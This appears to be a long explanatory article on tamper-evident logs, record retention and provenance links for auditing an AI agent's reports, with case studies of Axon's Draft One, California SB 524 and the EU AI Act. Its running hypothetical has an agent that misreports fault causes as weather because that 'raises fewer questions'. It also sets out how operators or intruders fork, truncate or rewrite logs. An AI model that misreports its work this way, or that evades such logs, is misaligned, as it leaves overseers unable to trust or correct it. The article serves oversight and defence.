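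An operator can still deceive witnesses by forking the log. The utility could maintain two versions, one with the recloser change for its own engineers and one without it for the regulator. Each version would have valid signatures and pass every inclusion and consistency check. The engineers and the regulator can detect the fraud only by comparing heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries and different roots prove that the operator forked the log. If the numbers of entries differ, the engineers and the regulator can demand a consistency proof between the two heads, which the operator cannot produce. The IETF relies on such comparisons to catch operators who show different versions of a log to different people. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers pass heads among themselves or that the operator publish each one publicly.

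Crosby and Wallach point out that a log is no longer tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will audit a particular head. Random checks can be enough to catch repeated tampering. If auditors check a random 10% of heads, an operator who issues 20 false ones has about a 12% chance of escaping notice, and one who issues 50 has about a 0.5% chance. But a single false head escapes notice 90% of the time, so random checks alone would be a poor defence against one important deletion.

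### Keys that change after every entry

The newest entries are the easiest to remove. If someone deletes the last three entries from a hash chain of eight, the remaining five still form a valid chain. A witness who holds the head for all eight would notice the deletion, but not changes to entries written after that head. If the witness last received a head at 14:00, an intruder who breaks into the log server at 14:50 can rewrite everything logged since 14:00 without being detected.

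Forward integrity addresses this case. It means that somebody who takes over the machine cannot undetectably alter the entries that it wrote before the break-in. Bellare and Yee (2001), in a paper whose first version dates to 1998, applied keys with this property to access logs. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an early version of their 1999 journal article, describe a working scheme. It uses a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only somebody with a secret key can compute. The log server and a trusted machine elsewhere share the first key, A₀. Leaving out the encryption, the server does the following for entry j:

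Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)
Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Yⱼ is the hash-chain value for the entry and Zⱼ is its tag. The server permanently erases each key as soon as it has computed the next one, so an intruder who arrives after entry 8 finds only A₉. To forge entry 5 they would need A₅, and nobody can invert H to recover it from A₉. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

The intruder could still delete entries 6 to 8 and leave the first five with their valid tags. In this scheme he cannot then continue or properly close the log, because any new entry, including the closing one, would need A₆ for a valid tag. The trusted machine detects the deletion when it next receives the log. *Accountability of Things* (2023) uses a related method to protect smart devices that send their logs in irregular batches. The device overwrites each old chain value, so an intruder lacks the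 value he would need to cut off unsent entries.

Schneier and Kelsey let the designer choose how often a machine contacts the trusted machine. A machine that is likely to be broken into often should send its entries almost continuously, while one at low risk can send them less often. Log servers can also store each other's chain values, so that an intruder who wants to rewrite one log undetected also has to alter copies on machines he doesn't control.

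Changing keys protects earlier entries only from someone who breaks in later. An operator who kept A₀ can compute every later key and rewrite the entire log, including its tags. Crosby and Wallach therefore design for an operator who may be dishonest from the first entry, and rely on auditors who hold copies of the heads. The utility has reason to both change keys and give auditors the heads, since intruders may break in and its regulator may not trust it.

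### Two recent systems

The gateway logs a few hundred entries an hour, so it can easily compute a tag for each one. Operating-system records, which the utility needs to detect calls that bypass the gateway, can arrive far faster. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built Nitro, a system for such records on Linux.

Many loggers queue events before writing them to disk. An attacker who gains full administrator rights quickly enough can edit the queue before any protection applies. Nitro computes each event's tag inside the operating system's kernel as the event happens, then changes the key immediately. It also keeps a running tag that covers all entries so far and occasionally saves a copy to disk. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted beside the log, so an attacker could delete recent entries and restore the tag that matched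 the shorter log. Nitro encrypts the saved copies to prevent this. Investigators can also use these copies to determine how much of an altered log remains trustworthy.

Each processor core has its own keys, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. On a 36-core machine, the secrets take up about 1.2 KB, compared with 3.2 MB for KennyLoggings. Zhao and colleagues report performance 10 to 25 times better than that of existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in more ordinary workloads. Their figures for lost data are at least as important:

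| System | Log data lost, mail-server simulation | Log data lost, compiling the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 (tamper-evident) | 93.9% | 30.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | 35.7% | 9.8% |
| eAudit (no tamper evidence) | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The group tested its own system under deliberately extreme loads, but the figures show how adding integrity protection to an existing logger can make its record less complete. Overload can also confuse an investigation, because an entry lost before the system signs it leaves no trace in the tags, while one lost afterwards makes the check fail just as if someone had deleted it.

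Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, designed their system for the tool calls of AI agents. Each event has eight fields, covering the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent used, the code versions and who delegated the task. The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every batch of 100. It then ties each batch to the one before:

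Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of the batch's tree. The 32-byte value Rₜ goes onto a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The full event contents stay in a separate encrypted store and the chain holds only their hashes, which also makes it easier to delete personal data later.

Recording an event takes a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain JSON log. The slowest 1% of recordings take about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. These delays probably don't matter to an agent whose model takes seconds to respond.

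Bindschaedler and colleagues also simulated four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With blockchain as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figures overstate how well the hash chain would detect edits by a determined operator. The chain missed only the edit to the final entry, which has no later entry to expose a change. The other nine edits broke the next link, so the simulated attacker cannot have recomputed the rest of the chain. An attacker who did would have escaped detection at all ten positions. The Merkle batches would not reveal the edits either unless their roots were already stored off the machine. The 100% figure for forks also depends on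 someone comparing the forked log with the public values.

### Write-once storage, witnesses and blockchains

Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it takes hardware that cannot erase what it has written, such as a write-once disc. Paper also works. The astronomer Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through his laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked machine to keep a record that could not be erased. Today's products often enforce the write-once rule in software on ordinary disks, so an insider with full privileges or physical access may defeat it. Crosby and Wallach similarly note in their slides that the security of write-only appliances depends on their working correctly.

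| Method | Cost | Whom one must trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Space for every entry for as long as the rules require | The device's maker and whoever controls the device | Someone changes an entry before it reaches the device, or destroys the device |
| Outside witness | Little storage; staff time or a service fee | The witness, not to collude with the operator | Someone changes entries newer than the last head; the operator forks the log and nobody compares heads |
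| Public blockchain | From about $0.002 to $6.89 per anchor | The network, to keep running and preserve its history | Someone changes entries newer than the last anchor; the company loses the entries and only the hash survives |

Bindschaedler and colleagues projected the blockchain prices from 100 transactions on a test network, with ether at $2,500. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. The cost depends on the number of anchors, however many events each one covers. If the utility anchored one head an hour, it would pay about $1,157 a week on Ethereum or 39 cents on the layer-2 network. Many layer-2 networks rely on a single operator to order transactions, so an outage at that operator could delay an anchor.

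A blockchain is worth its complications mainly when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient for internal audit, and say a public log or time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. Their cost comparison is a reasoned estimate, since they didn't test these alternatives against their own system, but it is enough to guide the utility. A write-once copy preserves the entries, and the regulator is an obvious witness if it agrees to store 168 short heads a week. A blockchain would add little unless, for example, the utility and the recloser's manufacturer disputed whose agent had sent a command.

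### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries. A Merkle tree would preserve the agent's false "vegetation" codes unchanged. Schneier and Kelsey observe that after a break-in, the attacker can make the machine write any entry with a valid tag.

Sealing a log does not show that every event was recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their system detects the loss of an entire batch, but not the absence of a single event that never reached the recorder. The gateway can reduce this risk by numbering each command before it reaches the recorder, so that a missing number shows up as a gap, but this does not reveal commands that bypass the gateway.

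Special hardware might make the log a more reliable record of events. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's tamper-evident log to an aircraft crew's logbook, which may be accurate but still depends on the crew's honesty and care. A flight recorder is credible because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Similarly, some processors can produce a signed measurement of the software they are running, so an outsider can check that the gateway runs the published code. This would make it harder to disable recording unnoticed, but the outsider would have to trust the hardware vendor, and the utility would still have to close other routes to the controllers.

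Times in the log need the same caution, because the recorder can write "14:02" in an entry it creates at 15:30 and the chain will still verify. Hourly heads narrow down when the entry was added. If it is absent from the 15:00 version and present in the 16:00 version, it was added between those times, whatever its time field contains.

### Sealing the log before the agent reports

At 15:00 on Friday, the log server issues a head for the week and the witness returns its receipt. The utility tells the agent to write its summary only after both steps, because otherwise somebody who had read the summary could edit the log to match it before the head was issued. The head would then protect the altered version, and the engineer's comparison would find no discrepancy.

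The summary should also quote the head. According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), one can show that a document existed before a certain moment by using it to cause an event that others can observe, and that it was created later by including something nobody could have predicted. The witness's receipt proves that the log existed in that form by 15:00. Quoting the head proves that the agent finished the summary after the log reached that form, because nobody could have known the head in advance. The agent may have drafted most of the text on Thursday, but it can no longer change the sealed entries to fit.

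The hourly heads have to continue through the week, because sealing the log on Friday doesn't protect against an agent that tampered with it on Tuesday. The utility also needs another head after the agent has finished. This head covers the summary, so nobody can swap it for a better one later, and the queries the agent ran while writing it, which the engineer may need to tell a lie from a mistake. If a controller's event log arrives on Saturday, the recorder adds it as a new entry, and any correction to the summary quotes the later head.

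## Keeping the material that the summary leaves out

To check the agent's summary, the engineer needs the material the agent worked from, including everything the summary left out. The witness's receipt proves that Friday's log has not changed since 15:00, but the log may contain only hashes. If somebody deleted the fault reports behind those hashes on Wednesday, she could prove that a report once existed but could not read it.

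### What has to survive

| Material | What the engineer can check with it | How companies commonly lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Source inputs (sensor readings, crew notes, recorded calls) | Whether "vegetation" fits what the crew reported | The retention period ends, or software turns a call into text and deletes the recording |
| Unescalated remainder (the 9,950 other items) | Whether the agent held back something important | Routine tickets expire sooner than escalated ones |
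| First drafts and earlier versions | Who introduced or removed a statement | A new version overwrites the old one, or the software discards drafts by design |
| Reasoning text | What the agent had considered when it wrote the summary | The model's provider returns only a summary, or the harness condenses a long transcript |

Many companies keep important records for years and routine ones for weeks. That makes sense when a person with nothing at stake decides which records are routine, but at the utility the agent decides. If the utility deletes routine tickets after 30 days and escalated ones after seven years, then when the agent labels the 120 recloser reports "vegetation, routine", the evidence against that label will be deleted after 30 days. The utility should therefore keep routine and escalated tickets for the same period.

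Gray (2026), a civil-rights lawyer, objects to the Los Angeles police department's plan to delete nearly 12 million recordings that it classes as "non-evidentiary" in *LAPD body-camera deletion policy puts future evidence preservation at risk*. A recording can become evidence long after it is filed as routine, for instance when a person who appears in it makes a complaint.

Overwriting destroys material without anyone deciding to delete it. If the agent changes a ticket's cause code from "relay fault" to "vegetation", an ordinary database may keep only the second value, so the recorder should store each change as a new entry. Transcripts can be overwritten too. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task many harnesses replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. The same model often writes that summary, so unless the harness saves the full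 text first, the engineer may be reading the agent's own account of its work in place of part of the original transcript.

The retention period has to cover the latest check anyone will make. If the regulator reviews outages once a year and may take another three months to ask questions, material from the first week of the year has to be kept for at least 15 months. Once an incident is open, someone other than the agent must also be able to suspend deletion of anything that might be relevant to it.

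### When the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning

By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered reasoning models that returned a summary of their reasoning instead of the raw text. According to Anthropic's documentation, a different model wrote the summary. Customers of these services never receive the raw text, so their own retention settings cannot save it.

Suppose the utility's agent reasons, "The delay change probably explains the trips, but weather is defensible and raises fewer questions." The summary might read, "Considered several causes of the trips and settled on weather." This describes the step fairly but omits the one fact the engineer needs, that the agent had the setting change in mind.

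She can still see from the harness's record of queries that the agent had retrieved the change history. The raw reasoning would only have supported that finding.

The utility should store the summary, labeled as a summary, with the provider's request number and the exact model version. Some providers also return the full reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer can send back so the model continues from where it stopped. These blocks are worth keeping, but only the provider can decrypt them, and it may discard the key unless the contract forbids it. For decisions about live equipment, the utility could instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own servers and record the reasoning text as the model produces it.

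### What storage costs

Assume that each of the 10,000 weekly items takes up 50 kB, enough for a fault report, some sensor readings and a few pages of notes:

10,000 × 50 kB = 500,000 kB = 0.5 GB a week
0.5 GB × 52 = 26 GB a year

Large cloud companies charge roughly two cents per gigabyte a month for standard storage. At that price, storing a full year of this material costs 52 cents a month, and storing three copies costs $1.56. Storage cost is therefore no reason to discard the 9,950 items that the agent didn't escalate.

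Recordings cost more. The other rows in this table use invented but ordinary figures.

| Material | Assumption | Per week | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reports and notes | 10,000 items of 50 kB | 0.5 GB | 26 GB |
| Reasoning text | 10,000 items of 20 kB | 0.2 GB | 10.4 GB |
| Customer calls | 2,000 calls of five minutes at 64 kbit/s | 4.8 GB | 250 GB |
| Crew videos | 100 videos of ten minutes at 5 Mbit/s | 37.5 GB | 1,950 GB |

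The total is about 2.2 terabytes a year, or $45 a month at the same price, and videos account for 87% of it. That is still cheap for a utility, but a police force whose cameras record for hours every day would pay much more. A company that can't afford to keep all its video can keep all the text and delete video sooner, provided the agent can't influence which videos are kept.

Staff time costs more than disk space, because somebody has to search the archive, protect it and answer requests for its contents. Some companies delete material so that nobody can request it.

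### Police reports drafted by Axon's software

Axon sells body cameras and software to police forces. Its product Draft One writes the narrative part of a police report from an officer's body camera audio. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps. The system transcribes the recording, and the officer can request a draft five minutes after the camera stops. He selects the incident type and a length, and can type or dictate extra details. The draft contains marked gaps for facts missing from the audio. He edits the text, types his name under a statement that he has reviewed it, and then submits the report or pastes the text into his department's own records system.

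In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported from police records, emails and Axon's manuals that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. When an officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, the draft was gone. If the finished report said that a suspect made a threatening gesture, no record showed whether the officer had added this or the software had inferred it from the audio.

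Axon had designed the product this way. One of its product managers told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. Another manager pointed out that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to save every draft. The Ars Technica article *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports that Axon responded to the investigation by saying that only the final, approved report had ever been saved.

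The word-processor comparison works for a report with one author. As EFF objected, a Draft One report has two, and the officer signs to confirm that he has checked the software's work. Without the draft, a supervisor cannot tell whether an officer corrected ten errors or signed without reading. The footage, if it survives, can still show whether the final report is true, but the supervisor cannot tell who made an error or how often officers catch the software's mistakes.

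Axon's other defence was that the system logs every use. The logs recorded when an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but in 2025 departments had trouble searching them. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which requires a disclosure in each report, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for "draft one". Axon itself tracked which reports used the tool, and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to find them.

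Axon could also compare drafts with finished reports. A paper by Axon (2025), from a data programme for police agencies, describes comparing each generated draft with the report the officer submitted and storing the results. In another project under the programme, Axon deletes the pairs of drafts and reports within six hours. The obstacle for a court or defence lawyer was therefore Axon's choice of what to keep, rather than a technical limit.

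### What California's law requires

California passed Senate Bill 524 in response to tools of this kind. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an association of public defenders sponsored the bill, and organisations representing police chiefs and officers opposed it. The governor signed it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A police report written with AI must now name every AI program used and include a standard notice and the officer's signature confirming that the facts are true. AGORA's *California SB 524*, a copy of the law from a database of AI laws, also sets out what the police must keep.

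| Subject | What the agency must do | What the section leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Keep the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence" | Later versions, and any details the officer gave the software |
| Author | Keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI | Which sentences that person changed |
| Source footage | Identify in the audit trail any video and audio used | How long the footage itself must last |
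| Retention period | Keep the draft and the audit trail for as long as the official report | How long that is, which depends on other rules |

The third row shows the most serious gap. An audit trail can correctly identify a recording that the department deleted years ago. The checker then has the draft and the final report but cannot compare either with what people said. Other rules may protect footage from a criminal case, but this section does not.

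The law also states that a draft is not the officer's statement. This protects officers from having to answer for the software's words as their own, and may make police less reluctant to keep drafts. An earlier version of the bill required the AI program to maintain the audit trail. The final law gives that duty to the agency, so a department cannot excuse a missing trail by blaming its supplier's product.

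### What Axon and the police have changed

When the governor signed the bill, EFF noted that police could comply only if Axon changed Draft One, officers saved the drafts themselves, or departments stopped using it. Axon changed the product, and the guide, revised in May 2026, describes a setting that retains the original draft, with a release planned for December 2025. Administrators can download the drafts, and the audit trail records downloads, deletions and changes to the retention settings. A separate usage report now covers all of an organisation's users at once, which removes much of the difficulty EFF found with searching.

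The setting is off by default, so a California department has to switch it on before its first AI-written report. A second setting deletes a draft when the department deletes all the footage the draft was based on. If a department keeps footage for two years and reports for seven, this setting deletes the draft five years before SB 524 allows. Axon tells departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than the evidence.

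If a department redacts a narrative while partially sealing an incident, the system also deletes the whole original draft unless somebody has downloaded a copy.

Axon also doesn't store the details that an officer types or dictates before the software writes the draft. The audit trail shows only that he supplied some. This matters when a checker compares the audio, the first draft and the final report to find where a statement came from:

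| In the audio? | In the first draft? | In the final report? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The software invented it, or the officer supplied it before drafting |
| No | No | Yes | The officer added it while editing, perhaps from what he saw |
| Yes | No | No | The software left it out and the officer did not restore it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The officer removed it |

The first two cases look identical unless the first draft is kept, and so do the last two. Even with the draft, the first case has two possible explanations, and the checker would need the officer's typed or dictated details to choose between them.

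Some departments have responded to the law by keeping AI out of their reports. SB 524 requires a policy even from agencies that use no AI, and the San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order issued the day before the law took effect, did not authorise any generative AI program for writing reports. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026) reports that seven months later the department asked suppliers for information about such tools, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million, and described this as an exploration phase. The Los Angeles police have a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a drafting tool, and say that officers will have to review their reports before submitting them.

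Elsewhere, the change has mostly been in written guidance. In *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department summarised the duties for staff and said that a manual addition or field directive would follow. The El Segundo Police Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Police Reports* (2026) is a training bulletin that sets out the new requirements and prohibits or strictly limits AI-written content. These documents show what departments have told their officers to do, which is weaker evidence than a count of reports whose first drafts can be retrieved.

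Missing source material has begun to affect court decisions. In Arizona, where SB 524 doesn't apply, a court commissioner released a drink-driving suspect because a state trooper had used an AI tool called Truleo to write his statement, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. According to the statement, all its facts came from the trooper's own account, but that account was not attached. The commissioner could not tell how much the AI had written, so he could not weigh the allegations. In a case involving Draft One, he found probable cause for some charges but gave the narrative limited weight for a similar reason. The police had disclosed their use of AI in both cases, but only the original material could have shown how much the AI contributed.

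### Medical notes without the recording

Hospitals had the same problem earlier. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model, sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke. In one test recording, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript added a knife and several killings. Nabla, whose medical tool was based on Whisper, had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits and erased the original audio for what it called data safety reasons.

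Nabla required clinicians to check and approve the notes. A doctor can do this from memory the same afternoon, but a colleague who questions the note a month later has only the text. Inventing a plausible detail is also more dangerous than inventing killings, because it doesn't sound absurd. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts testimony about an HIV-positive patient who mentioned pine needles in his yard. The AI described him as an intravenous drug user. Anyone listening to the recording would hear "pine needles" and catch the mistake immediately, but the finished note reads like any other medical history.

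Practice still depends on the product and the hospital's settings. Some services delete the audio once the note exists. Others, such as Abridge, let clinicians trace a passage in the note to the matching part of the conversation, but only while the hospital keeps that material. Consultation recordings are sensitive, so hospitals have good reason not to keep them for ever. One compromise is to keep each recording until the patient and the next clinician have had a chance to dispute the note, and to suspend deletion if either does.

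### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

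These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly beforehand (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of electricity. If the utility operated in the EU, an agent that changes recloser settings might well count as high-risk, but one that only wrote weekly summaries probably would not.

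Six months of the utility's text comes to 13 GB, so keeping it for the minimum period takes little storage. But the company could easily meet the legal minimum without keeping anything useful, because the Act refers to events and does not expressly require the fault reports, drafts or reasoning text behind them. An entry that reads "14:02, item closed" might satisfy it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 12 does require the log to include the input data that led to a match. It doesn't require the inputs that produced no match, so an auditor who wanted to find people the system had missed would need more than the legal minimum.

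### Deleting personal data from a sealed log

A fault report may contain a customer's name, phone number and the fact that she depends on a dialysis machine at home. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep such data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Exceptions include legal obligations and legal claims, so the utility can justify keeping some reports for an investigation, but not keeping everything indefinitely in case it proves useful.

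The utility can delete the customer's report without breaking the log's proofs if, as in *Agent Flight Recorder*, the log holds only a hash and the content is stored separately. The recorder then adds an entry recording who authorised the deletion, when and under which rule. Crosby and Wallach's logs also let an operator prove that it deleted only entries that an agreed policy allowed. For example, each hash in the tree could also cover the latest expiry date among the entries beneath it, so an auditor could confirm that every entry in a deleted branch had expired.

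However, a plain hash can reveal the deleted content if an intruder can hash every possible value and look for a match. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and one modern graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so trying them all would take under ten seconds. A cause code chosen from a list of 40 would take at most 40 attempts. EU data-protection authorities noted this weakness in a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, and classed hashing as a way to disguise personal data rather than make it anonymous.

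The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the recorder combines with the content before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ x)

Here x is the content, r is the salt and c is the value in the log. The recorder draws a new 32-byte salt for each item and stores it with the content, never in the log. To delete the item, the utility destroys both x and r. An intruder who guesses the right phone number still cannot confirm it without also guessing r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The salt has to stay secret, unlike the password salts that websites often store in plain view, because anyone who had it could test phone numbers against c.

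This still requires the utility to find every copy of the content, including backups and write-once discs. The recorder can avoid that search by encrypting each item with a separate key and storing the keys elsewhere. Destroying a key then makes every copy of that item unreadable at once. If many customers shared one key, erasing one customer's call would erase all the others' too. The utility has no reason to share keys, because 32-byte keys for 10,000 items take up only 320 kB a week.

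Destroying the key works only if no copy of it survives, so the key store needs its own short and strict backup rules. The encrypted content also still exists, and somebody could read it if the cipher were ever broken, so regulators may not always accept this as erasure. Hashes in the log still need a salt, because an intruder can guess the phone number from a plain hash without touching the encrypted copy.

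The utility has less to delete if it separates the fields. If the customer's name and phone number have one salt and key, and the switch ID, time and fault description have another, it can erase the first group and keep the second. The engineer needs to know that 120 reports came from the same group of switches, but not who called. Free text is harder to divide, because a customer may mention her illness while describing the fault. Someone other than the reporting agent should do the redaction and record what type of information they removed.

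Once the content is deleted, the engineer can still prove that an item existed, roughly when it entered the log, and that the deletion followed the rules. She can no longer read the item to check whether the agent gave it the right cause code. If somebody checked it before the deletion, she can read that person's notes, but she has to trust them.

Destroying the salt also prevents the engineer from authenticating a copy of the complaint later. If the customer kept her own copy and produced it in a dispute a year later, the engineer would need the salt to hash it and show that it matched the original exactly. The same calculation would let an intruder confirm a guess, so destroying the salt prevents both.

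## Linking each claim to the record it rests on

By Friday afternoon the utility has a sealed log, the fault reports behind it and a one-page summary. To check a single sentence of the summary, the engineer still has to work out which of the 10,000 items it came from. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) describes the same problem in scientific papers. The author knows which evidence supports which claim but leaves much of that out of the prose, so every reader has to reconstruct it. If finding the support for one sentence takes five minutes, doing so for a 30-sentence summary takes two and a half hours. The engineer, her manager and the regulator would each have to spend that time.

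A provenance link, a pointer from a claim to the exact entry or passage it rests on, removes most of the searching.

### What a link contains

The utility's large transformers have pumps that circulate cooling oil. Suppose the summary says, "The pump on transformer T-4 stopped because a bearing failed." The link behind that sentence needs four fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sentence 12 of the summary | Ties the link to one statement |
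| Entry identifier | Entry 48,213 | Finds the crew's note |
| Position | Characters 212 to 234, "outboard bearing seized" | Highlights the words that matter |
| Hash | The value stored in entry 48,213 | Shows that the note is the version the agent read |

When the engineer clicks on the sentence, a viewer fetches the note and its salt, hashes them together and compares the result with the hash in the link. It also checks an inclusion proof for the entry against the log head quoted in the summary. If both checks pass, the viewer opens the note at the highlighted words. If the utility has since deleted the note under its retention rules, the link leads to the entry that recorded the deletion.

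The link has to identify an entry, not just a ticket, because tickets change. If the crew corrects Friday's note on Saturday, the link still opens the original text, and the viewer should show the engineer that a later version exists.

Ordinary web citations have no such protection. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine AI search and research tools and could not retrieve about 15% of the web addresses the tools listed, because of paywalls or missing pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by checking reports against the copies of web pages in each system's log. It also used the log to discard any cited address that the system had never retrieved.

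The utility's software can apply similar tests before the summary goes out. It should reject a link if the entry doesn't exist, if the agent never opened it, or if the quoted words don't appear at the stated position. These tests need no judgement and would catch errors like one reported in *ReportBench* (2025), where Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system for counting bus passengers and cited a web address that didn't work.

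### Documents, passages and log entries

| The link leads to | Suitable claims | What the reader has to do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole document, such as a 60-page inspection report | "An inspection took place in March" | Search the document | It covers the right topic but doesn't contain the claim |
| A passage | A cause, an observation, a quotation | Read a sentence or two | The surrounding text changes the meaning |
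| A log entry | What the agent or the equipment did, and when | Read a few fields | It records a command but not its effect or the reason for it |

Links to specific passages are already commercially available. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Anthropic service that returns citations accurate to the character. Extracted passages sometimes lose context they need, however. Hirsch and colleagues found this in 3.8% of the snippets extracted by one research system, Nvidia's AI-Q, and 6.4% of those extracted by another, MS-Agent. The viewer should therefore open each passage inside its document.

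A link can also show how the entry bears on the claim. Ma's prototype connects claims and evidence with labels such as "supports" and "contradicts", and *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that links should make contradictions visible. If the summary blames the recloser trips entirely on branches, the engineer needs a link to the crew note about twigs on the line, which supports that claim, and a link to the command that shortened the trip delay, which contradicts it.

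A link must also lead back to the raw record. The utility's agent might write notes every day and compile Friday's summary from them. If the summary cites Tuesday's note, the engineer can confirm only that the agent has been consistent. Similarly, MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cite notes that another part of the system wrote instead of the source documents.

### Thirty-seven pump faults

The summary also says, "There were 37 pump faults this week." No passage contains that number unless the agent wrote it there. Links to 37 tickets would show at least 37 faults, but the engineer would still have to search the other items for more.

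A total needs a link to a stored query, which is the exact search that produced the number. The software saves the query, the log head that fixes which entries it covered, the result and the identifiers of the matching tickets. For the pumps, the query might be:

Count tickets where
equipment = pump
type = fault
reported = from last Friday 15:00 to this Friday 15:00
status ≠ duplicate

The engineer reruns it on the log as it stood at that head and gets 37. Without the head, she might get a different number on Monday because tickets had changed over the weekend.

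The matching number shows only that the agent counted correctly under its own definition, so she also has to read the query's conditions. When she removes the last one, which excludes tickets marked as duplicates, the result rises to 41. She opens the four extra tickets. Three are real duplicates, where a crew and the control room reported the same fault. The fourth is for a pump that broke down on Tuesday, was repaired, and broke down again on Thursday. The agent had marked the second breakdown as a duplicate, and the query relied on that status, so it ran correctly but left out a valid ticket. The correct total is 38.

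The claim "Outages rose slightly" needs two queries, one for each week, using the same definition of an outage. "No setting changes contributed to this week's faults" needs a search for setting changes, and a result of zero is meaningful only if the gateway would have recorded them. Crosby and Wallach's flagged trees can prove that the search missed no flagged change.

The software should run the query and insert the number into the text, so that the agent cannot mistype or invent it. Hirsch and colleagues saw a third research system, TrajectoryKit, repeatedly invent a precise statistic and cite a source that did not contain it. They excluded figures in tables from their measurements, so we can learn little from their scores about how well these systems handle totals.

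### Who makes the link, and when

The agent can add links as it writes, putting an entry identifier after each sentence while the material is in its context. These links may show what the agent actually used, but Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) warn in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that nothing guarantees this.

Alternatively, the agent or another program can search for support after the text is finished. Wallat and colleagues call these links unfaithful by design, because the search had no part in producing the sentence. This method also finds support for false claims too easily. Among 10,000 fault reports, at least one will almost certainly mention wind, so a search for support for "mostly because of weather" will succeed whatever the real cause was. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saxena and colleagues that compared links made during writing with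 links added later and found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness.

A third method uses a separate search tool that takes each finished sentence and retrieves the most relevant entries from the whole record, including entries that count against the sentence. The agent chooses neither the search terms nor the results. This tool could find the recloser command that the agent left out, but it cannot show what the agent relied on. The agent can still influence the search by writing vaguely, since a sentence like "some equipment issues occurred" matches almost everything.

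The utility would do best to have the agent link each claim to its record as it writes, and then run the separate tool. An entry that the tool ranks highly but the agent didn't cite is a good place for the engineer to start.

### Measures of citation quality

Researchers commonly use two ratios:

- Citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need a citation
- Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

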